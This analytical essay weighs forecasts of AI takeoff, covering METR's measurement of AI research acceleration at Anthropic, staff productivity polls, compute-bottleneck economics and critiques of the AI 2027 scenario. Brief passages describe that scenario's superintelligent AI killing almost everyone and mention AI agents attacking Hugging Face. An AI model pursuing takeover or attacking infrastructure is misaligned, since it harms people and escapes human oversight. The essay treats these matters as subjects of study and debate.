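Todd's ranking suggests that people close to the work forecast more accurately, since company leaders scored better than experts, and experts better than the public. But it has no separate score for former employees, and LEAP's experts included computer scientists, economists and think-tank staff as well as 57 industry professionals. The evidence about former insiders is still limited to two people and three texts, and Kokotajlo wrote one of those texts before he became an insider.

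The closest thing to a fair comparison between an insider and an outsider comes from the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo and Lifland have worked for years with the same model and data. Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster, has never worked at a lab. Kokotajlo's dates have consistently been earlier. When the *AI 2027* model put superhuman coding in December 2028, Lifland set his own median at 2030 to allow for unknown problems, and in August 2026 he still thought the later date looked more accurate. By November he too expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If it arrives then, Kokotajlo will have been closer to the truth than Lifland, but that would be only one result from one pair of colleagues. Kokotajlo also doesn't treat his own experience as decisive. He chose a doubling time of five months, longer than the survey evidence suggested to him, partly because he deferred to Lifland and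 another researcher.

A generally bullish outlook could explain most of these scores without any inside knowledge. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to make more aggressive predictions about benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. When progress is fast, such people score well wherever they have worked, as Todd did. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take a person three hours with 80 percent reliability, but it reached that level in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which looked about right in October. He was also more bullish than most on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but his prediction of 32 percent by the end of 2026 was far too low, as the actual score in September was 94 percent. Separating knowledge from optimism would require seeing how the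 same people score in a year when AI progresses more slowly than expected.

Specialized knowledge didn't help much in an earlier large forecasting tournament on existential risks, which began in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields were almost equally accurate on short-term questions. Both groups beat educated members of the public, but they didn't beat simple algorithms. The tournament is only indirect evidence about lab insiders, because it covered far more than AI and academic specialists don't see what lab employees see.

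All three scenarios have done better on technology and money than on institutions. Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions were weaker on society, Aschenbrenner misjudged open-source competition, and *AI 2027* overestimated both public concern and the leading company's advantage over its rivals, which its team now puts at two months at most. Social predictions may be harder for everyone, since few political trends are as regular as the growth of compute. Still, accurate benchmark forecasts are little reason to trust the same author's predictions of what a president would do.

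The scores so far don't settle whether there will be a takeoff. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that people who expect an explosion of AI progress make much the same predictions as those who expect something slower and messier, until AI becomes very powerful. Lifland thought there would be useful evidence earlier, though he worried that people would misread it or fail to change their minds. One reader of the newsletter described *AI 2027* as two stories, an ordinary one that runs until early 2027 and a huge leap after that. Lifland and Kokotajlo have so far been able to grade only the ordinary one.

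## Measurements of research automation inside the companies

Whether the second half of *AI 2027* comes true depends mostly on how much AI speeds up AI research. Company employees seem well placed to judge this, since they use the newest models all day, often months before anyone else can. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI gave widely different answers in 2026. An outside evaluator also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

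### Faster researchers and faster progress

A company can have a very large labor uplift, meaning a gain in its researchers' productivity, with only a modest acceleration in the progress of its models. This can happen when researchers write code much faster but still have to wait for chips.

Labor uplift is harder to judge than it sounds. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a test. A company's labor uplift is four if it would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have technical staff who work four times as fast without getting tired. The extra speed has to apply to everything the staff do, including meetings and thinking.

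That is a demanding standard. Suppose a researcher spends half of a ten-hour day coding, and AI makes the coding 20 times faster. The coding now takes 15 minutes, but the other work still takes five hours, so the whole day's work gets done less than twice as fast. The researcher might easily report a much bigger speedup after seeing how much faster the coding went.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

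The best measurement of acceleration so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment, and from 12 August to 29 October a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed around 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

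Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and METR warned that progress on messier work might not have sped up as much.

The published part of the case uses an index from Epoch AI, a research group, that combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Anthropic keeps its own version, which includes models it has never released. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

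METR gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

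When METR added other developers' models to the analysis, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the 1.4 less reliable. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The difference matters because a company that has doubled its speed might be at the beginning of something like the takeoff in *AI 2027*, while one moving 1.4 times as fast is just making good progress.

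METR was more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speedup, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, AI alone makes progress 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, depending on how one divides up the speedup. Lifland and colleagues used 1.7 in November, when they moved their forecasts to earlier dates.

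The 80 percent is a subjective judgment, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about it. Brinsa reports that one of them thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. These employees have years of experience and full access to the models, so working at the company evidently isn't enough to tell how much of the speedup comes from AI. An employee sees one team's work, but the question is about the whole company over more than two years.

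METR's interviews produced some information that only insiders could have known. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that employees said AI couldn't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but described "signs of life" there. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Lorica (2026) considered the central finding significant despite the wide range in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, which seems fair, since even at 1.3 progress would be clearly faster than before.

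### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR could say that it had seen more evidence, list some of what was removed, and tell readers which conclusions depended on the removed evidence, but it couldn't describe some of the redactions without revealing their contents.

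Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. His concern about competitors is plausible, because a chart showing exactly which parts of research AI has sped up would be useful to anyone trying to do the same. But the company under examination also decides what to remove.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled its speed. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated the claim. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate of just under two times the speed. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from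 one of the private indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, set at twice the fastest rate the company had sustained before AI contributed much to the research (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thought the company had already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

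A reader who had only the public report would have had a less alarming picture than the company's own researchers had. This doesn't mean Anthropic lied, since someone who believes the answer is 1.9 can truthfully write "less than two".

Readers of METR's report can check the index, at least roughly, but because of the redactions, for the rest they have to trust people who saw things they aren't free to describe. Kokotajlo asks for the same kind of trust when he writes about OpenAI. METR has some advantages over a single former employee because it sent a team, reported that the team disagreed, and looked at records as well as talking to people. Even so, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

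### Twelve times faster, or 1.3?

Anthropic's employees estimate their own speedup from AI to be much higher than METR estimates the company's to be. In informal Slack polls, employees used emoji to vote on how much faster the best internal model made them, and by October 2026 the average was a factor of about 12. Earlier that year, a factor of four had been reported for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic first used internally, and Redwood Research had thought even that very unlikely.

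METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. But 12 doesn't contradict a doubling of progress, because the polls measure labor uplift. Cotra worked backward from the doubling to see how large an uplift it would require:

1. AI capabilities grow through more training compute and through better methods. If AI improves only the methods, they have to improve about two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double.
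2. Better methods require both labor and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments stays on its old trend, the labor uplift has to be the square of the speedup in methods, so between four and nine.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Keeping up the new pace therefore takes more and more labor, which brings the uplift needed today to perhaps ten.

Cotra compares this to putting every Anthropic researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for each day outside. Cotra acknowledges that the estimate is very uncertain, but it is close to what the staff had said.

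Karthik Tadepalli at first found this sort of calculation persuasive and published one like it, in which a sevenfold uplift was enough to explain most of the acceleration. In Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he changed his mind after working out what that uplift would mean. If AI really made a company's researchers seven times faster, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of them, or 91 percent of its experimental compute, to giving up the AI. He suspected that Anthropic's researchers would disagree with this if asked.

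OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question and published the survey in *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026). According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. He converts both answers to a labor uplift of about 1.3.

The conversion uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which Tadepalli sets out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Progress in methods is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a team loses 30 percent of its compute, the compute term falls to 0.7^0.45, or about 0.85. To make up for the loss, the labor term must rise to about 1.17, which requires multiplying labor by 1.34 (1.34^0.55 ≈ 1.17). The headcount figures fit a simpler rule, that speed rises with the square root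 of the number of people. Losing 40 percent of the staff leaves a team at about 77 percent of its old speed, and an uplift of 1.3 restores it. The same rules give the trades that larger uplifts would justify.

| Labor uplift from AI | Compute worth giving up to keep it | Researchers worth giving up to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | about 30% | about 40% |
| 7 | 91% | 98% |
| 12 | 95% | 99% |

Hardly anyone who clicked on an emoji for 12 can have meant the bottom row.

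### Why the two questions get different answers

Part of the gap arises because OpenAI asked researchers to compare the newest AI with GPT-5.2, which was already useful for coding, so 1.3 understates the gain over having no AI at all. If GPT-5.2 had already made researchers one and a half times as fast, the total gain would be about two. But for the total to reach 12, GPT-5.2 would have had to make them about nine times as fast, which is hard to believe. The two groups also work at different companies with different models, though the models probably don't differ enough for one group to benefit several times as much as the other.

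A larger part probably comes from the tasks people have in mind. Tadepalli wrote his review of METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken a full working week without AI, a fivefold speedup. He writes that he might have been tempted to give that figure if asked about his productivity, but that it described one burst of work that suited AI unusually well. Most people remember a day like that better than a day of meetings.

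AI also leads people to do things they wouldn't have done before. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up. Suppose AI now sets one up in an hour. The researcher may well report this as a speedup of perhaps 12 times. But nobody had thought the experiment was worth two days, so the company gained one experiment of middling value for an hour's work, which is good but far short of a twelvefold gain.

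The wording of the question also affects the answers. Tadepalli bets that people who say they are 12 times as productive wouldn't say they were 1,100 percent more productive, though the two mean the same thing. In a Slack poll, colleagues can also see the votes, and at a company whose leaders talk openly about AI improving itself, giving a low number might feel like admitting that you use the tools badly.

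OpenAI's question also has faults. No researcher has ever had to trade colleagues for a model, and many would feel bad about offering to give up half the team. The result depends on Greenblatt's exponents too. If they were 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for labor, giving up 30 percent of compute would imply an uplift of about 1.7. Still, asking people what they would give up makes them consider their whole job, including the parts that AI doesn't help with, as a measure of labor uplift should. The answer to the trade question deserves more weight than the emoji, though the true figure for Anthropic is probably well above 1.3.

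Tadepalli also expects it to be somewhat higher. He estimates that uplifts like those in OpenAI's survey would speed up overall progress by only 10 to 12 percent. If METR is right that Anthropic has doubled its pace, most of the acceleration would need another explanation. He proposes growth in experimental compute, which METR didn't rule out. Cotra's calculation can't show whether he is right, because it assumes that AI is responsible for most of the doubling.

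Other measures of activity have the same weakness as the polls. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI's earlier report, published in September and also called *Research acceleration* (2026), described researchers writing more code and running more experiments, but warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with these figures.

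METR has been skeptical of staff surveys even when they suggested low risk. In its February risk report, Anthropic cited an employee survey as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way because it had a small sample, coarse questions and a framing that could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this conclusion on other evidence.

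### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR had reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed. In a trial in early 2025, it randomly allowed or barred AI use on real tasks done by experienced open-source developers and compared how long the tasks took. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them about 20 percent slower.

The trial tested the AI coding tools of early 2025, so it is outdated as evidence that such tools don't work, though people often cite it as proof. The developers' mistake is more lasting evidence, because even after doing the work themselves they got the direction of the effect wrong.

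Someone who feels 20 percent faster but is 20 percent slower has overestimated their speed by a factor of about one and a half. If Anthropic's employees are off by the same factor, their figure of 12 becomes eight, which is still very large. The trial is a good reason to distrust self-reports in general, but an error of that size would be far too small to reconcile the polls with OpenAI's survey.

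METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but reported in February that more and more developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour for tasks they had chosen themselves. Those who took part had become choosier about which tasks they submitted. The study therefore lost the developers who expected the most from AI, and probably the tasks where AI helped most, so its newer results likely understate the speedup.

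The developers who refused were turning down money to keep their AI, a trade that OpenAI's researchers only imagined making. This suggests that the developers valued the tools a good deal, though part of the reason may be that they found work without AI tedious, even if it wasn't slower. A frontier company running a proper trial on its own researchers would face all these problems, and it would have to take its best tool away from some of its most expensive staff for weeks.

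### Secondhand experience inside the labs

Current insiders may also be seeing less of the work directly. Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*) and quoted Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam added that he struggled to engage deeply with the model's explanations and proposals through the day. He wrote that researchers in every part of the work were coming to depend on the models "even to perceive the world".

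Selsam is one person, and Kokotajlo chose the passage to support a warning. It is also unclear from the passage whether AI speeds up Selsam's work, since a researcher might stop reading code because the AI writes it well or because there is too much to read. But if Selsam's habits are common, researchers who estimate their own uplift are relying partly on the AI's account of what it did and whether it worked, whereas the developers in METR's trial at least knew what they had written.

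Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both left OpenAI in April 2024, one month into the period that METR uses as its slow baseline. Neither has worked at a lab during the acceleration or used a coding agent there as OpenAI's researchers do today. Their memories of how long experiments took and what people waited for therefore apply to the "before" half of METR's comparison.

Kokotajlo's testimony shows that he now relies on information available to any well-read outsider. He quoted Selsam's public statement about what research is like inside OpenAI, and cited recent estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use around half their compute for research. He also complained that OpenAI gave METR too little access after AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave METR six days on its premises and let it investigate only one of several incidents. Kokotajlo's first policy recommendation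 was to make the industry much more transparent.

A former employee's experience still helps him choose what to ask for. Someone who has worked at a lab knows that a model's release date is weak evidence of when it started to matter, and would ask when most employees got access to it. Brinsa singles out that date as one of the most useful facts METR obtained. A former employee would also ask how quickly the compute for experiments had grown, and which experiments people now ran that they used to skip. He can't make Anthropic or OpenAI answer these questions, though either company could do so in an afternoon.

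Friends who still work at the companies can fill some of the gap, and the AI Futures Project gave their opinions some weight in April when it moved its dates earlier. But confidentiality usually limits them to saying how fast the work feels, and that kind of evidence has produced answers as far apart as 1.3 and 12.

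## Economic models of compute and other physical limits

Some critics think that people from software companies underrate physical limits. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, geohot (2026) makes this argument about *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's later proposal, and suspects that its authors would struggle to change a bike tire. He once expected AI to improve itself and suddenly take off, but changed his mind while working at comma, which sells a hardware product about as complex as a cell phone. He writes that suppliers ship the wrong part, chips warp in the oven, a boat from China takes three weeks however clever the AI is, and a factory needs three months to make a chip.

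Little of this applies to the takeoff in *AI 2027*, because OpenBrain's AI improves software before it builds anything. The limit that matters there is compute for experiments, which Kokotajlo and his co-authors take into account. In September 2027 OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. *AI 2027* says all this labor makes algorithmic progress only about 50 times as fast, because OpenBrain is "heavily bottlenecked on compute". A month earlier, China's leading developer moves at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips. Both sides therefore accept that compute limits research, but they disagree about how much.

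### A formula for labor and compute

Economists often use one formula for things that take two inputs to produce. For AI research it is:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, for example how fast algorithms improve. L is research labor, from people or AI systems, and K is the compute for experiments. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labor matters relative to compute. The exponent r, which is below 1, describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). If the elasticity is above 1, a lab short of chips can make up for much of the shortage with more thought, for example by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, adding researchers soon helps little, because they spend most of their time waiting for results.

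Suppose a is 0.5, and labor, compute and output all start at 1. AI then multiplies labor by seven while compute stays fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/7 + 0.5), or 1.75. Adding more labor shrinks the first term in the denominator toward zero but leaves the second at 0.5, so output cannot exceed 2.

| Elasticity | Output with 7 times the labor | Output with 1,000 times the labor | Labor needed for 50 times the output |
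|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | impossible |
| 1 | 2.65 | 32 | 2,500 times |
| 2 | 3.3 | 266 | about 170 times |

The elasticity makes a modest difference when labor rises sevenfold but an enormous one when it rises a thousandfold. So a measurement of today's speedup, such as METR's rough doubling at Anthropic, is weak evidence of how a takeoff would go.

*AI 2027* seems to belong near the middle row. Agent-4's copies do the work of about 15 million people at normal speed. If OpenBrain had 5,000 human researchers, its labor would have risen 3,000-fold, and an elasticity of 1 would give about 55 times the output. The match with 50 may be a coincidence, since the 5,000 is invented and Agent-4 is also better at research than any human. But the pace of the September chapter would be impossible with an elasticity of 0.5 and far too slow with an elasticity of 2.

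Greenblatt's formula, labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, is the same model with a = 0.55 and an elasticity of exactly 1. Tadepalli's calculations are therefore also based on an elasticity of 1.

### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from companies' past behavior. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, so the two inputs are probably good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

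They then tried a different definition of the compute input. Researchers may learn little about a huge model from a small experiment, so they may need bigger experiments as models grow. The compute input is then the number of experiments near the size of the best models that a company can afford, which depends on its research compute divided by the compute for a full training run. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages. With this definition, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor without extra experiments achieves nothing.

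A takeoff on fixed hardware is plausible under only one of these results. If the elasticity is above 1, automated researchers could set off an explosion as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, the chips limit research effort, and progress could explode only if each discovery made later ones easier to find. In that case, human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

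Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over the whole period, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. It also means that once they control for training compute, compute per employee varies only with the number of employees. The higher estimate falls from above 1 to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, though Whitfill and Wu call the results of all their checks qualitatively similar.

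Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) still cite this study in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* when they list experimental compute among several possible bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) omits experimental compute from its model and leaves it to future research. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and want more data.

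How tightly compute limits AI research depends heavily on how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand useful experiments with the compute that one full-size experiment would take. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage in extrapolation doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. But if AI became better at extrapolating than people are, the compute limit would loosen as AI improved.

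This ability is close to what Kokotajlo's team means by research taste, and the intern who spoke to Aschenbrenner described an example of it. The two men's experience at OpenAI is therefore relevant to a quantity economists have no good data on, though a few anecdotes are a poor substitute.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

Kokotajlo and colleagues answer the compute objection by arguing that smarter researchers can use compute more efficiently. Companies have been improving their efficiency for years, and a current insider has since given the argument more support. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that another co-founder,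 Sam McCandlish, wrote in a separate post that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. *AI 2027* gives Agent-4 about 4 × 10^28 operations, at least 400 times as many. Agent-4 is far more capable than any real model, so the comparison is loose, but the scenario may have overestimated how much training compute a company needs to stay ahead.

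Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits his point about algorithms, because researchers find better ones by running experiments, which need chips. Whitfill and Wu add that better algorithms don't necessarily relieve the shortage of compute. An algorithm that makes every experiment twice as efficient also makes the full training run twice as efficient, so the company can't run any more experiments near the size of its best model than before.

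### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Even with plenty of compute, a takeoff could stall because research gets harder. Chan and colleagues discuss a measure called the returns to research effort. Fully automated research speeds up over time if this measure is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from three areas of AI research.

Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that better software currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. If the average of three estimates of the returns to software research is right, each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or roughly 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now. The calculation leaves out limits on compute and data. Two of the three estimates have ranges that extend well below 1, where each doubling would take longer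 than the last. All three come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs.

The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam is much more skeptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that ideas get harder to find, so even a steady pace takes exponentially more resources, and companies may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. Impressive figures about what AI does inside the labs therefore translate into much smaller gains in progress. He also sees no sign of runaway acceleration.

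Naam published his essay on 27 September, less than six weeks before METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. That finding counts against his impression that little was speeding up. It is weaker evidence against his main claim, because a company's pace can double once and then stop increasing. Naam admits he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and asks for better data. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, remained agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions. By November, Smith (2026) doubted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that people should be having this debate at all.

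### How much of the speedup came from chips?

If AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a good reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli thinks it would be "crazy" for Anthropic not to have done this. In Greenblatt's model, experimental compute growing at twice its usual rate would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if researchers got no more help from AI. Tadepalli later estimated that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration once this extra compute is considered, compared with METR's guess of about 80 percent.

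Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the company's incentives, not from its records. Anthropic has begun to publish some of the data a better test would need. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, but a single snapshot can't show how quickly the part used for experiments grew. It is also unclear how to divide credit for progress between AI and the extra compute. If the company bought more chips only because AI had made them more useful, AI was partly responsible for the progress those chips made possible.

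The distinction matters for an in-house takeoff because thinking alone doesn't give a company more chips. The company can move chips from other work to experiments, but only up to a point. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the leading company to spend 35 percent of its compute on research experiments in 2027, so even if it stopped everything else, its experimental compute wouldn't quite triple. It would also have to turn away customers at a time when demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Once it had moved all its chips, it would have to wait for suppliers to deliver more. Tadepalli concludes that governments wanting to slow AI should consider limiting research compute.

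### From AI research to other fields

Tadepalli also questions what happens once AI can do AI research. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues treated the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task as a matter of more AI research. Many skeptics think progress would stall at this step because AI would need data from fields outside computing. METR measured only how AI was affecting AI research, so its report provides no evidence about this step. Tadepalli finds the skeptics' view plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) similarly doubts that general superintelligence would quickly follow, given how narrowly AI companies have come to focus on coding and AI research.

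According to Chan and colleagues, the fields might differ because a model can learn mathematics and coding by making many attempts and checking which ones worked, but in biology it may have to wait for slow, expensive and noisy experiments. Text from the internet won't make up for this, since its supply is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028.

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes two ways around a data bottleneck. After OpenBrain automates coding, its AI quickly builds training environments that teach the next models their weakest skills. By September 2027, the models also learn much more efficiently, though Agent-4 still needs about 4,000 times as much compute as a human brain to learn the same thing. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* identifies synthetic data and more efficient learning as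 central to such optimistic accounts.

The answer works best for skills that a computer can grade. A program can generate a million coding problems with known solutions, but it can't generate unmeasured facts about the immune system. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need fewer measurements and might find a great deal in existing papers that people have missed, but it would still need a way to find out when it was wrong.

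### Chips, power and factories

Dean's *Compute Forecast*, published with the scenario, covers physical limits in more detail than critics sometimes suggest. It counts compute in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Dean expected the world's supply to grow from 10 million units in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Each year, chips would become about 1.35 times as efficient and factories would produce 1.65 times as many. Advanced packaging, which connects a chip to its memory, and the memory itself would prevent faster growth. After 2027, the supply of silicon wafers would slow production growth to about 1.25 times a year. He expected AI to improve chip design only slightly by then, so the takeoff doesn't depend on AI building chip factories.

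The forecast has held up fairly well on power. Dean thought the leading company would use about 10 gigawatts by December 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and expects to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts each by the end of 2026. These figures support Dean's view of how fast companies can build, but they aren't evidence of how much research companies can do with a fixed number of chips.

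Some objections to the scenario's physics rest on a misunderstanding. The blogger Friedman assumed that OpenBrain had 100 million chips drawing 70 gigawatts, and a reader replied that, according to the compute forecast, the company uses only 18 percent of the world's supply. The mistake is understandable, because *AI 2027* itself states in a footnote about Agent-4 that "the project" has 100 million units.

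Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because people would still need time to run experiments, build supply chains for unusual materials and comply with regulation. But physical delays don't necessarily make a takeoff safer. They give the example of AI quickly designing both a virus and a vaccine. Defenders could still fall far behind, because the virus spreads by itself while someone has to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each person. *AI 2027* allows some time for physical work between its AI becoming superintelligent around the end of 2027 and killing almost everyone in mid-2030.

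### Do lab employees underrate the limits?

A writer's employer doesn't reliably predict their opinion about compute. Kaplan works at Anthropic, and current employees of Anthropic and OpenAI helped write Chan and colleagues' paper, which lists limits on compute, data and time. Field's interviewees raised compute in 11 of 25 conversations. Aschenbrenner treated compute as the main bottleneck in both his essay and his investments. Dean, an outsider, supplied the compute figures in *AI 2027*.

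Not all outsiders expect slow progress. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Patel (2026) defends his prediction of superintelligence by 2030. One reader asked whether he had a real job where he used AI every day, much as geohot asked whether the *AI 2040* team could fix a bike. Patel replied that he uses it daily and had spent a year and a half arguing that poor learning abilities hold the models back.

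The charge is more convincing for factories than for compute. AI researchers wait for chips all the time, so someone who has worked at a lab is unlikely to forget that chips are limited. Lab employees learn little on the job about packaging plants, power lines or biology laboratories, so geohot's experience is more relevant there than Kokotajlo's. But geohot's experience shows how long manufacturing takes when people do the planning and fix the mistakes, which may be a poor guide to how long it would take with millions of expert AI engineers.

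## What governments, rival companies and the public have done

Governments, competitors and voters could slow a takeoff from outside a lab, as could chip factories and power plants. Critics have complained that *AI 2027* gives these groups too small a role. By December 2026, the dates for some of its predictions about them had arrived.

### Would everyone else stand still?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made this complaint at length in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). He accepts the scenario's technology for the sake of argument but objects that only one side gets to use it. In the "race" ending, the leading AI becomes able to cover prairies with factories and kill almost everyone with biological weapons, while people's defenses hardly improve. Yet an infographic in the scenario shows cures for cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin argues that if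 medicine has come that far, people should also be much harder to infect by mid-2030.

He roughly estimates that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it by another factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce the spread 18-fold, so a patient who would have infected 15 people would infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. Sensors that look for unfamiliar viral genes would also make it hard to infect the whole world undetected.

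Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers with a good enough bug-finding AI could fix their software before anyone attacked it. Someone facing a superhuman persuader could use a slightly weaker AI of their own to point out the tricks. He admits that this works only if the leading AI doesn't already run every country's security forces, can't hack all their defenses at once, and hasn't convinced everyone that defenses are unnecessary. He concludes that building up one dominant company in the hope that its AI will be friendly is dangerous, and that the world is safer if others keep up.

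Kokotajlo replied in the comments on his own post, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agreed that relying on one dominant AI was a bad plan and that hostility to open-source AI was becoming riskier. He also expected a real conflict to be messier than the sudden massacre in the scenario, which the team had kept simple partly to save words.

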